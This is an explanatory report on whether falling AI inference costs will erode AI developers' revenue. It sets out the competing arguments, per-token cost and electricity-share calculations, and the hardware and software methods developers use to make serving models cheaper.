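# Falling AI inference costs and the revenue of AI developers

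## The argument that cheap AI will leave AI developers without revenue

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and charge people and businesses to use them. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen steeply since 2023. Some investors, analysts and bloggers argue that once a capable model costs little more to run than the electricity it uses, competition will push the price down to that level and most of the developers' revenue will disappear. OpenAI's leaders instead expect people to find so many new uses for cheaper AI that revenue grows.

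The best-known version of the premise comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". His forecast depends on the automation of data-centre construction. If machines could build data centres and make their chips cheaply, electricity would be the main remaining expense. In the same passage, he wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over one second. At ten US cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for the electricity of about 29,000 such queries. But that average mostly reflects short chats, and an AI agent working through a long task on its own can use many times more electricity.

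Altman treats the forecast as good news. He wants intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", a slogan he borrowed from the energy industry. At a summit in Washington in March 2026, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he conceded that the slogan "didn't quite work" for energy. A few minutes later he described the business of OpenAI and every other company that sells access to models as selling tokens, with customers buying intelligence on a meter as they do water or power. The two descriptions imply very different revenue, because a company can't charge by the token for usage it doesn't meter.

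### Models, tokens and the meter

A model is a very large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another, such as a question into an answer. Developers produce the file by training, in which many chips process a vast body of data for weeks or months before there is anything to sell. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Altman compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the second an adult then needs to answer a physics question. A developer pays for training once per model, regardless of the number of customers, but pays for inference with every request.

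Models read and write text in tokens, fragments of about three or four characters. Consumers mostly pay a flat monthly subscription or nothing, but AI developers charge by the token when software sends requests to their models through a paid interface called an API. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar gave the July 2026 prices of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, as $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million tokens written. At those prices, a request that sends 10,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back costs about a third of a cent.

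Some developers keep their model files private and sell only access, while others publish the files as open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Many companies can therefore sell access to the same open-weight model, and most of them paid nothing to train it.

### The four links

The argument that falling costs will ruin the developers has four links:

1. The cost of running a capable model falls toward the cost of the power it uses.
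2. Rivals with nearly equal models push the price down to that cost.
3. Use does not grow enough to make up for the lower price.
4. What remains cannot pay for training the next model.

If all four assumptions hold, revenue shrinks. A milder version of the argument assumes only price competition and expensive training. If each sale only covers the cost of serving it, a developer can sell a thousand times as many tokens and still have nothing to spend on a new model. This version doesn't require costs to ever fall to the price of electricity.

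The blogger jyn (2026), in *tokens too cheap to meter*, expects tokens to be as cheap as electricity within the decade because of steady gains in chips, in the software that runs models and in model designs that use only part of the network for each request. Comparing charts of model quality against cost for 2025 and 2026, jyn found that the cost of completing the tests had fallen about 100-fold. This decline is in the cost of finishing a given task, and jyn notes that the price per token of the most capable models has not fallen consistently. How close the cost of a task can get to the cost of electricity depends on whether it includes the chips, because electricity is most of the cost of an extra token only for a company that already owns the hardware.

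Kirk's essay *Unit economics vs. the singularity* gives the clearest explanation of why falling costs would lead to falling prices. A shorter version appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026 under the name Thomaaas. Kirk starts from ordinary business software, whose makers keep high margins because customers find it impractical to change supplier. A programmer, by contrast, can change AI models by switching one setting. Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, for a fraction of what the stronger one cost. If the distiller then publishes the model, anyone can sell access to it for the price of the computing, and the original developer has to match that price. Kirk concludes that an AI developer would be closer to Walmart, with its 3% profit margin, than to Microsoft, with its 43%.

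Kirk expects price competition to hurt the leading developers only if progress slows, because they can compete on ability while they keep improving their models. Kirk thought a slowdown likely because the US government had put export controls on Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model. The controls did not stop Anthropic from releasing a successor, Fable 5.1, which was among the most expensive and capable models on jyn's chart two months later.

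Altman accepts much of the argument about competition. In April 2026 he told Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, that huge margins in AI would be hard to get, and pointed to how easily customers had recently moved from a competitor's coding product to OpenAI's (Stripe, *A conversation with Sam Altman*). He had also told the Washington summit that the science behind capable models would soon be common knowledge, but he expected companies to differ in how much infrastructure they had and how well their models fitted into customers' work.

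Some buyers already talk about AI models as if they were a commodity, a product that people choose by price because they see no difference between sellers. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that some open models were as good "without the price tag". *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) compares an open-weight Qwen model from China, at $0.10 per million input tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $3.00. The two matched only on selected benchmarks, which doesn't show that they would do a company's work equally well.

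Those who doubt that growing use can make up for falling prices mostly reason from other industries. *Sam Altman's Explanation*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, cites Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. Cheaper sequencing should have greatly increased demand, yet Illumina's revenue will be roughly flat from 2021 to 2026. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the analyst Benedict Evans cites mobile data. Traffic on mobile networks rose by several orders of magnitude in twenty years and the industry now takes in about a trillion dollars a year, but the operators' shares have stayed roughly flat because companies further up the chain captured the value. Since the operators still have large revenues, their case supports the milder version of the argument but not the claim that revenue vanishes.

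Evans thinks everything visible today suggests that AI will become low-margin commodity infrastructure, and that a different outcome would require a change nobody can yet see. He also gives chip manufacturing as a counterexample. The cost of a leading chip factory doubled about every four years, the number of firms that could afford one fell from dozens to effectively one, and that firm, TSMC of Taiwan, earns good margins. If training costs keep rising, they could likewise reduce the number of AI developers. Evans warns that such analogies have no predictive value.

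### The case that cheaper AI raises income

Friar takes the opposing view in a post published on 31 July 2026. Her central claim is that more work becomes worth doing as useful intelligence gets cheaper. For example, a task that was not worth a dollar of computing may be well worth twenty cents. Customers then use more, their spending pays for research and infrastructure, and better models help to cut costs again. She reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model in the same family, helped OpenAI's engineers cut the cost of serving its models by 20%.

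Friar also disputes that buyers choose by the price of a token. She writes that they want a contract reviewed or a piece of software finished, and that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and human oversight. Suppose a cheap model charges ten cents an attempt and succeeds half the time, a strong one charges a dollar and succeeds nine times in ten, and every failure wastes five dollars of an employee's time. A finished task costs $5.20 on average with the cheap model and about $1.67 with the strong one. When failures are this expensive, models with different success rates are not interchangeable, and a rival cannot win the customer just by charging less per token. Friar's point is much weaker when failures are cheap or easy to spot, and she allows that a lower-cost model is the better choice when it meets the same quality bar.

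Friar's post gives stronger evidence about prices than about income. The day before, OpenAI had cut the price of Luna by 80% and that of a mid-sized model, Terra, by 20%. To earn the same revenue from each model, OpenAI would need customers to use five times as much of Luna and 25% more of Terra. She does not report how the cuts affected use of either model.

In an October 2026 podcast interview, Altman said that he disliked charging by the token and that OpenAI had planned to price its next generation of models by the task. Customers objected strongly, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the interview. They preferred to pay by the token, even if it cost them more, because they could not see how OpenAI would set a price for a whole task. Token prices are also easy to compare between sellers, which supports the prediction of a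 price war.

Altman and Kirk disagree less about margins than their conclusions suggest. Altman told Collison he would be happy for OpenAI to be a low-margin business forever, so long as it was huge and growing fast, and he called demand for intelligence "effectively uncapped" at a low enough price. In July 2026 an interviewer asked him how OpenAI would recover its training costs if competitors distilled its models. According to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he answered that distillation was not among his ten biggest worries, because a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training.

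AI developers have to cover training costs with the revenue left after paying to serve customers. If 5% of revenue is left, covering $100 billion in training costs takes $2 trillion of revenue; if half is left, it takes $200 billion. A developer with thin margins can therefore cover its training costs only if its revenue is very large and its training costs do not grow along with it.

### Usefulness, revenue, gross margin and profit

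People on both sides use the "value" of AI to mean at least four things. Usefulness is what the model's work is worth to the buyer, which can be far more than the buyer pays. Revenue is what the developer takes in. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, mainly inference. Profit is what remains after also subtracting training, staff and all other costs.

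These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer sells 10 trillion tokens a month at $2 per million and pays $0.80 per million to serve them. It then halves its price, and its customers respond by using twice as many tokens. The last column shows the same price cut if the developer also halves its cost of serving each token.

| Per month | Before | Price halves, use doubles | Serving cost per token halves as well |
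|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 10 trillion | 20 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Revenue | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost of serving | $8 million | $16 million | $8 million |
| Gross margin | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Training and other costs | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Profit | $2 million | −$6 million | $2 million |

In the middle column, revenue is unchanged and the developer has gone from a small profit to a loss, even though use has doubled. To earn its original $12 million after serving costs at the new price, the developer would have to sell six times as many tokens as at the start, which would triple its revenue. The price cut in the last column is harmless because cost fell as fast as price. A price cut that passes on a saving leaves the margin unchanged, but one forced by a competitor without a matching saving reduces it.

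Because gross margin and profit differ, Altman could tell reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was "profitable on inference" and would be very profitable if it did not pay for training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Profit itself can be measured in more than one way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, and reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. The accounts show a loss of about $80 billion for the same period, because Anthropic's rising share price forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors.

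## What it costs to produce a token, and how much of that is electricity

Electricity is only about 2% to 10% of the cost of running an AI model, on the estimates below, because the chips cost far more than the power they use. The price of AI can fall to the cost of electricity alone only when chips are idle, and in 2026 companies were competing for chips.

### The cost formula

The cost of a token is the cost of running a machine for an hour, divided by the number of tokens it produces in that hour:

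cost per million tokens = hourly cost of chips, power, building and staff ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × share of time in use)

A machine that costs $20 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens an hour makes a million tokens for $2 if it is busy all day, and for $4 if it is busy half the time.

An owner works out the hourly cost of chips by spreading their purchase price over the years they will last, then adding electricity, cooling, the building, networking and staff. A renter pays one hourly price that covers all of this and the owner's profit. The formula leaves out training because it is a one-off cost. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) adds it as a separate term, the cost of training divided by all the tokens the model will ever serve.

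The number of tokens a machine can produce in an hour depends on how many requests it handles at once. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, starts with one chip answering short requests. In each step the chip writes one token for every request it is handling, and the step takes

seconds per step = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

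Here N is the number of parameters, the numbers that make up the model, and p is the size of each in bytes. B is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second, C is the number of calculations it can do per second, and b is the number of requests it is handling. The chip has to read the whole model from memory once per step, however many requests it is handling, while the number of calculations grows with the number of requests. Adding requests therefore makes each token cheaper until the calculations take as long as the reading, which happens at b = p × C ÷ 2B. For Nvidia's H100 chip and two-byte parameters, that is about 300 requests. Adding more requests beyond that makes users wait longer without making tokens cheaper.

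Utilisation, the share of time that chips are in use, is below 100% because a host (a company that runs models for customers) needs enough chips for its busiest hour. According to Zhou (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has charged half price outside peak hours since August 2026, partly to earn money from machines that would otherwise be idle.

### Why output costs more than input

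A chip can process many tokens of a prompt at once because all the text is already there. The model has to write its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip normally reads the model from memory again, so the parts that do the calculations spend most of their time waiting. Erdil estimates that a chip writing with Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, uses about 17% of its computing capacity, while a chip reading a prompt probably uses 50% or more. Input should therefore cost about a third as much as output, which was close to the ratio in OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

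Cache reads cost least because the chip skips most of the calculation. A model stores intermediate results for every token it processes. If the next request begins with the same text, the host can load those results instead of recomputing them, and pays only to store and move the data.

The same stored results make output more expensive in long conversations, because the chip must read all of them each time it writes a token. The model Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes per token, so with 100,000 tokens of text, the chip reads 36 gigabytes for every token it writes. Erdil estimates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, assuming a chip costs $2 an hour. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token and costs about a sixth as much to run on long texts at low speed. Most hosts charge the same for an output token regardless of the conversation's length, so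 their prices only roughly follow their costs.

### Kimi K3 on one server

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia products, ran it on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. With 32 simultaneous users, the server generated 1,126 tokens a second, or about 4.05 million an hour. Each prompt was about as long as its answer, so the server also processed about 4.05 million input tokens an hour.

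Zhou combined this result with the cloud company Runpod's rental price for a B300, $8.99 an hour. Eight chips cost $71.92 an hour, and dividing by 4.05 gives about $17.7 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens together. K3's list price for the same tokens is $18 ($3 for the input and $15 for the output). A host paying Runpod's price would keep about 30 cents, and only if the server were full around the clock.

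Electricity accounts for very little of the $17.7. NVIDIA lists its eight-chip B300 server as using 14.5 kilowatts. At ten US cents a kilowatt-hour, an assumed price for a large industrial customer, the server uses $1.45 of electricity an hour. That is 2% of the rental price, or about 36 cents for a million tokens each way. If cooling and other losses add 30%, the share rises to 2.6%. At twenty cents a kilowatt-hour, it would be about 4% before those losses.

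K3 probably costs much less than $17.7 in normal service, partly because the cost per token falls when a server handles more users at once. In Openzeka's tests, the server generated 101 tokens a second with a single user, which would cost about $198 for a million input and a million output tokens at the same rental price. With 64 users it generated 1,759 tokens a second, which lowers the cost to about $11.4. However, each of the 64 users got only about 27 tokens a second, compared with 35 when there were 32 users, and one request in ten waited more than 1.1 seconds for its first token.

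The server was also about the smallest that can hold the model. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that hosts K3, puts the model's files at about 1.56 terabytes, against 2.3 terabytes of memory in an eight-chip B300 server. The remaining memory has to hold the stored results for every user. The smallest set-up that Umans considers useful in production is larger than this. Openzeka also fixed every prompt and answer at 128 tokens, far shorter than in most real work, and warns that its figures are for comparing software and do not represent production.

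### Owners, renters and idle chips

Runpod's price is also high. In *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026), SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys chip prices, puts the retail rental price of a B300 at $3.00 an hour, a third of what Runpod charges. Its *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* gives a total cost of $2.26 an hour for a very large cloud company that owns its chips. The table uses all three hourly rates and Openzeka's result for 32 users to calculate the combined cost of a million input tokens and a million output tokens, which together sell for $18 at list price.

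| Cost of one chip for an hour | Server always busy | Busy half the time | Busy a quarter of the time | Electricity's share of hourly cost at full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.99 (Runpod rental) | $17.7 | $35.5 | $71.0 | 2% |
| $3.00 (retail rental) | $5.9 | $11.8 | $23.7 | 6% |
| $2.26 (large owner) | $4.5 | $8.9 | $17.8 | 8% |

A large owner could leave the server idle three-quarters of the time and still cover its costs at K3's list price, while a host renting from Runpod would lose money if utilisation fell below about 99%. Electricity's share of the owner's costs is four times its share of the renter's because the same power bill is part of a much smaller total. Adding 30% to the power bill for cooling would bring the owner's share to about 10%.

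If better software lets a server produce twice as many tokens an hour while drawing the same power, the costs of chips and electricity per token both halve, so electricity's share of the cost does not rise. Gartner (2026), a market research company, forecasts that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, because of better chips, better model designs and higher utilisation, among other things. Electricity's share could stay about the same after such a fall. Higher utilisation would raise it a little, since an idle chip uses less power but costs its owner just as much.

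Electricity would make up half of the large owner's hourly cost only if all other costs fell from about $2.08 per chip-hour to about 18 cents. That would require much cheaper chips and buildings, which Altman's forecast assumes.

### The same chips doing an agent's work

SemiAnalysis also measured K3 on B300 chips in August 2026, using recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. At 50 tokens a second per user, one chip processed 6,083 tokens a second, counting input, output and cache reads. At the large owner's $2.26 per chip-hour, this is $0.10 per million tokens. Zhou's calculation gives an average of nearly $9 per million input and output tokens, more than eighty times as much for the same model and type of chip.

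The chip's hourly price accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of about 22 comes from the number of tokens per chip, mostly because the two tests counted different kinds of token. A coding agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so most of each request is text the model has already processed. SemiAnalysis notes that the cached share of input approaches 100% as a session gets longer. Openzeka's server had to compute nearly everything from scratch. The cost per million tokens is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of input, output and cache reads.

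Serving each user faster also raises the cost per token, because a chip that answers faster handles fewer requests at a time. In the August tests, K3 cost $0.08 per million tokens at 30 tokens a second per user and $0.31 at 200. The choice of chip had a similar effect. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) compares five systems at 50 tokens a second, and their costs range from $0.08 per million tokens for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 to $0.26 for AMD's MI355X.

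K3's list prices are well above these costs. Its cheapest tokens are cache reads, at $0.30 per million according to Umans, so any mix of tokens sells for at least three times the $0.10 per million that a busy chip costs a large owner. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 0.8 cents per million tokens in this kind of work.

### When price can fall to the cost of electricity

The lowest price a seller will accept depends on whether it has to pay for the chips to make the sale. Short-run marginal cost is the cost of producing one more token when the chips are already paid for, and it is mostly electricity. Long-run marginal cost also includes the chips and buildings. For the large owner in the table, a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost about 36 cents in the short run and $4.50 in the long run.

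Suppose this owner has an idle server and a customer offers $1 for those tokens. The owner is better off accepting, because $1 leaves 64 cents after paying for electricity, even though the full cost is $4.50. If a rival also has idle servers, it can offer 90 cents, and the two can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 36 cents. This only happens if the chips have no better use, such as training the owner's next model.

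Once all the chips are busy, the owner can serve another customer only by turning one away or installing another server. The price then has to match what the customer turned away would have paid, or cover the whole cost of the new server. Even when there are spare chips, a price that covers only electricity can't last, because owners would stop replacing chips as they wore out. Capacity would shrink, or demand would catch up with it, until the price covered the chips again. The long-run price floor is therefore long-run marginal cost, which includes the chips as well as the electricity.

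The lowest price a host will accept for tokens produced on rented servers depends on its contract. A host that rents by the hour can return the server, so it will not sell for long at less than the rental price. A host with a fixed contract owes the rent whether or not it uses the server, and the rent usually includes electricity. Its short-run marginal cost is close to zero, so in a surplus it could sell below the cost of electricity.

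Some cost models leave the chips out. Xing writes the marginal cost of a token as

marginal cost = energy price ÷ (hardware efficiency × algorithm efficiency)

where algorithm efficiency is the number of tokens produced per calculation. Xing measures hardware efficiency in computing speed per dollar, which does not give a result in dollars per token. The formula works if hardware efficiency means calculations per kilowatt-hour, but it then gives only the electricity bill, which is the short-run cost.

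Xing believes that many providers have had spare capacity and have sold tokens below even that cost to win customers. In Erdil's comparison with 2024 prices, however, at least one host, Fireworks, which sells access to open-weight models, charged more than the estimated cost of renting the chips for two Llama models, though less than twice as much. K3's prices are also far above the cost of electricity, although many companies sell the same model. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex, 2026) listed 26 hosts on 5 October 2026, with a lowest input price of $0.652 per million tokens and a lowest output price of $9.00. Together these prices are about 27 times the electricity cost in Openzeka's test, and the multiple would be higher on a server that produced more tokens for the same power.

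Xing expects shortages to push token prices up, because a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build and demand can jump within days. There were signs of a shortage in China by mid-2026. Caixin's *The AI Token Takeover in China* (2026) reported in July that demand was rising far faster than many executives had expected and that companies were competing for computing power. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Moonshot, the maker of K3, had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. If the report is right, the company was looking for chips it could not easily buy.

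Surpluses occur regularly outside peak hours, which allows a small test of the theory. DeepSeek's off-peak price is half its peak price. By the large owner's figures, a price that covered only electricity would be about a twelfth of the full cost of serving.

### Were DeepSeek's prices close to the cost of electricity?

*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), a June article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites an unnamed industry insider who said DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens. The article gives no figures for that cost. A few weeks before it was published, DeepSeek had cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%.

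DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the API business aims to earn back the cost of its equipment within ten months, according to Zhou. If the equipment lasts five years, at that rate it would bring in about six times what it cost. This pricing rule does not fit the claim, because a company that sold tokens for the price of electricity would never earn back the cost of its equipment.

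DeepSeek reported a gross margin of 82.9% on API sales for the first seven months of 2026. If the cost of serving customers takes up the other 17.1% of revenue, customers pay roughly 5.8 times that cost, so they pay at least 5.8 times the cost of the electricity. If electricity is 8% of serving costs, as it is for the large owner of a B300 server, customers pay about 70 times the cost of the electricity.

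The seven months include the period before the price cut, so the margin in June may have been lower. The worst case assumes that the 82.9% margin applies only to the time before the cut, that DeepSeek cut every price by 75%, and that its costs stayed the same. Serving costs would then take about 68% of revenue and electricity about 5%, so customers would still be paying about 18 times the cost of electricity. The margin probably fell by less than this, since a technician quoted in the same article said that the V4 models needed only 27% of the computing power of the previous generation.

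The remark is more plausible for cache reads alone. DeepSeek's price for them on V4-Pro fell to 0.025 yuan per million tokens, about 0.4 cents. K3's electricity cost of about 0.8 cents per million tokens is an average over cache reads, new input and output. A cache read uses less electricity than the average token, and K3 is a larger model than V4-Pro, so DeepSeek's price could be close to the electricity cost of cache reads. At K3's list prices, one output token brings in as much money as fifty cache reads, so a host can sell cache reads for little more than the cost of electricity and pay for its chips with revenue from other tokens.

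## How developers make inference cheaper

Developers make tokens cheaper mainly by generating more of them per chip-hour. In 2026 tests, a new generation of chips cut the cost of a token by one-third to two-thirds, and a redesigned model can save more than that. Competitors can adopt most of these methods within days or months, because developers and chip makers publish them.

Under the cost formula, developers can make inference cheaper by lowering the hourly cost of the machine, raising the number of tokens it produces per hour, or keeping it busy for more of the day. Most of the methods below raise the number of tokens per hour.

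### Newer chips

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares Nvidia's new Rubin chip with the GB200, which is one generation older, using results that the cloud company CoreWeave obtained on a pre-production rack of 72 chips. A Rubin chip costs its owner $3.57 an hour, against $1.84 for a GB200, but its tokens cost about a third less when each user received up to 100 tokens a second, and two-thirds less at 200. At 200 tokens a second, each Rubin chip therefore produced almost six times as many tokens as a GB200.

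The saving grows with speed because a chip that has to answer quickly can handle fewer requests at a time, and the older chips' output drops faster as the number of requests falls. At 300 tokens a second, Rubin's tokens cost a fifth as much as those of the GB300, an improved version of the GB200, but only because the GB300 could barely run at that speed. NVIDIA advertises that Rubin has up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, measured on AI agents writing software at 160 tokens a second. On short single requests, Ibarra and colleagues found a gain of two to four times at speeds up to 200 tokens a second. The type of work explains part of the difference, since long conversations suit Rubin's larger and faster memory.

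The gap in work per dollar between chip generations also depends on software. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found in *AgentX* that Nvidia's B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as the older H100 on the open-weight model Qwen3.5. Chips of the H100's generation run Kimi K3 poorly, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes to a lack of tuned software. The same chips ran DeepSeek R1 well for years because engineers kept improving the code for it.

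### OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI designed an inference chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three open-weight models. Electricity is at most about a tenth of the cost of running a model, so using less of it lowers the total cost only a little. The efficiency matters more when a company cannot get enough power, because a site that gets 1.7 times as many tokens from each watt can serve 1.7 times as much demand. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that data-centre power limits OpenAI more than its budget does.

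By OpenAI's figures, a GB300 produces about 20% more tokens than Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and 30% more on Kimi K2.5, though Jalapeño draws half as much power. Jalapeño's effect on cost therefore depends on the chip's price. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño and Rubin produce almost the same number of output tokens per dollar, partly because Broadcom takes a smaller margin than Nvidia. Rubin's results included token drafting, a software method described below, and Jalapeño's did not, so Jalapeño could become cheaper than Rubin.

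OpenAI supplied the numbers, and SemiAnalysis staff watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory. The tests used short single requests, which are easier to tune for than an agent's long sessions. OpenAI planned to start installing the chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most production in late 2027.

### Serving more requests at once

In Openzeka's test of Kimi K3, a million tokens cost about 17 times less with 64 users on the server than with one. Adding users lowers the cost per token until their stored results fill the chips' fast memory.

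Quilici and colleagues measured this limit with recorded agent sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A server with eight B300 chips had room for about 43 million tokens of stored results. With 384 sessions running, 91% of the text it needed to reuse was in fast memory. An eight-chip B200 server has two-thirds of the memory but room for only 22 million tokens, because the model's files take up the same space on both. With 196 sessions running, only 73% of the text was in fast memory, and the server fetched nearly 20% from slower memory. The two servers performed similarly per dollar, so the extra memory mainly increased the number of users one machine could serve.

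Hosts also have to send each request to the chip that holds its conversation. In a test with MiniMax M3, another open-weight model, one set-up split the stored results among four chips, and no chip could use another's share. When a conversation returned to the wrong chip, that chip had to process all of it again. The server reused 29% of the text when it could have reused 96%. In a similar run, this set-up produced 40% fewer tokens than one in which the chips shared the results.

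Better software of this kind can cut costs quickly without new hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists eleven comparisons from autumn 2026, each of the same model on the same type of chip 30 to 60 days apart. Costs fell by 21% to 81% in ten of them and rose by 7% in the other. The median change was a 53% drop. Costs are unlikely to keep falling this fast for any one model, since engineers find the largest savings soon after its release.

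Software can matter more than the price of the chip. When each user of the open-weight model GLM 5.3 received 150 tokens a second, Nvidia's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's. Quilici and colleagues calculate that AMD's chips would have been less cost-efficient even if they had been free, because their owner would still have paid for power and hosting.

### Storing numbers with fewer bits

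Developers usually train a model with most of its parameters stored in 16 bits, and hosts then round them to eight or four bits. At four bits, a chip can read the whole model from memory in about a quarter of the time, and the model leaves more memory for conversations. The calculations are faster too. DeepSeek counts a four-bit calculation as a quarter of a 16-bit one.

Rounding a model's numbers too much makes it less accurate. Rubin chips can store each number as a three-bit code that points to one of eight values shared by a block of 512 numbers. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3 would take up 1,094 gigabytes in this format, compared with about 1,488 in the usual four-bit format. It would fit on four Rubin chips instead of six, not counting the memory needed for conversations. They warn that accuracy will depend on how well developers choose the shared values.

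Four-bit numbers are already standard. Nearly all the results in SemiAnalysis' autumn comparison use them, so current costs include most of the saving from switching to four bits. Rubin's three-bit format would reduce the size of a model by only another 26%.

### Activating only part of the model

In a mixture-of-experts model, such as Kimi K3, each layer contains many small networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, according to NVIDIA. The hardware does far fewer calculations per token but must still hold every parameter in memory, and Kimi K3 is too large for one eight-chip B200 server. The design is therefore cheap only when many users share the hardware.

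DeepSeek took this further with V4.1-Flash, which it released on 10 September 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model with 552 billion parameters that uses 16 billion for each token it writes but only 8 billion for each token it reads. Most prompt tokens go through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers, and the model calculates the stored results that the last 20 layers need directly from the output of the twentieth. This removes nearly half the work of reading a prompt, which suits agents because they read much more than they write.

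Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash matched V4 Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third as many parameters and a quarter as many active ones. DeepSeek attributes part of this to better training data, so the design alone does not explain it.

### Shrinking the stored conversation

V4.1-Flash also shrinks the stored results that make long conversations expensive. It stores 890 bytes per token, plus a small fixed amount for the most recent part of the conversation. After 100,000 tokens, the 890 bytes add up to about 89 megabytes, compared with 36 gigabytes for Mistral Large 2.

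According to DeepSeek (2026), V4.1-Flash needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk space that V4-Flash needed for cached conversations. DeepSeek achieved this by letting several layers share one set of stored results and rounding those results to four bits. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) explains that splitting the layers into two halves did not contribute, because every layer in the second half would still store its own results.

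V4.1-Flash uses less disk space because it discards some results that V4-Flash saved. These results come from the short window of recent text that each layer processes in detail. When the user returns, V4.1-Flash recalculates an approximation of them by reprocessing the last window of text. DeepSeek reports a negligible loss of quality.

According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, the older V4-Flash already needed only 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2, at a length of one million tokens. V4.1-Flash needs a quarter of that, or 2.5%, so the cache became about 40 times smaller in two releases. When a conversation grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more calculations to write each token. However, Wccftech's *DeepSeek Aims At Memory Shortage With Latest AI Model* warned of the older V4 models that compressing a conversation so heavily can make a model miss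 details buried in it.

### Drafting tokens with a small model

Speculative decoding reduces how often a chip has to read the large model from memory. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass, as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own. With the usual checking rule, the quality of the text stays the same.

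If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, suggests drafting seven tokens at a time for V4-Flash. If the large model accepted 80% of them, each pass would produce about 4.2 tokens instead of one. At 50%, it would produce only 2. Predictable text, such as routine computer code, therefore benefits most. The chip also wastes calculations on rejected tokens, which matters more when it is already busy with many requests.

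Shan and colleagues estimate a three- to fivefold overall saving. Once a host uses drafting, later improvements are smaller. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that improved drafting had increased its token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

### Training small models on large ones

Developers also distill their own large models into smaller ones that can do much of the same work. A smaller model has fewer parameters to store and needs fewer calculations, so a chip can produce more tokens in an hour. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the small model writes the answers and the large one scores them token by token, so that the training corrects the small model's own mistakes. DeepSeek used this variant in the last stage of training V4.1-Flash.

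The gain from distillation is hard to isolate because DeepSeek did not publish results for V4.1-Flash without it, and other developers rarely say how much of a small model's ability came from a larger one. A small model also saves money only on work it does well enough. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

A competitor can also distil a model if it can buy enough of the model's answers. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with protections against this that are similar to those on its largest public model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* summarises an open letter in which technology companies ask policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with the unlawful extraction of models.

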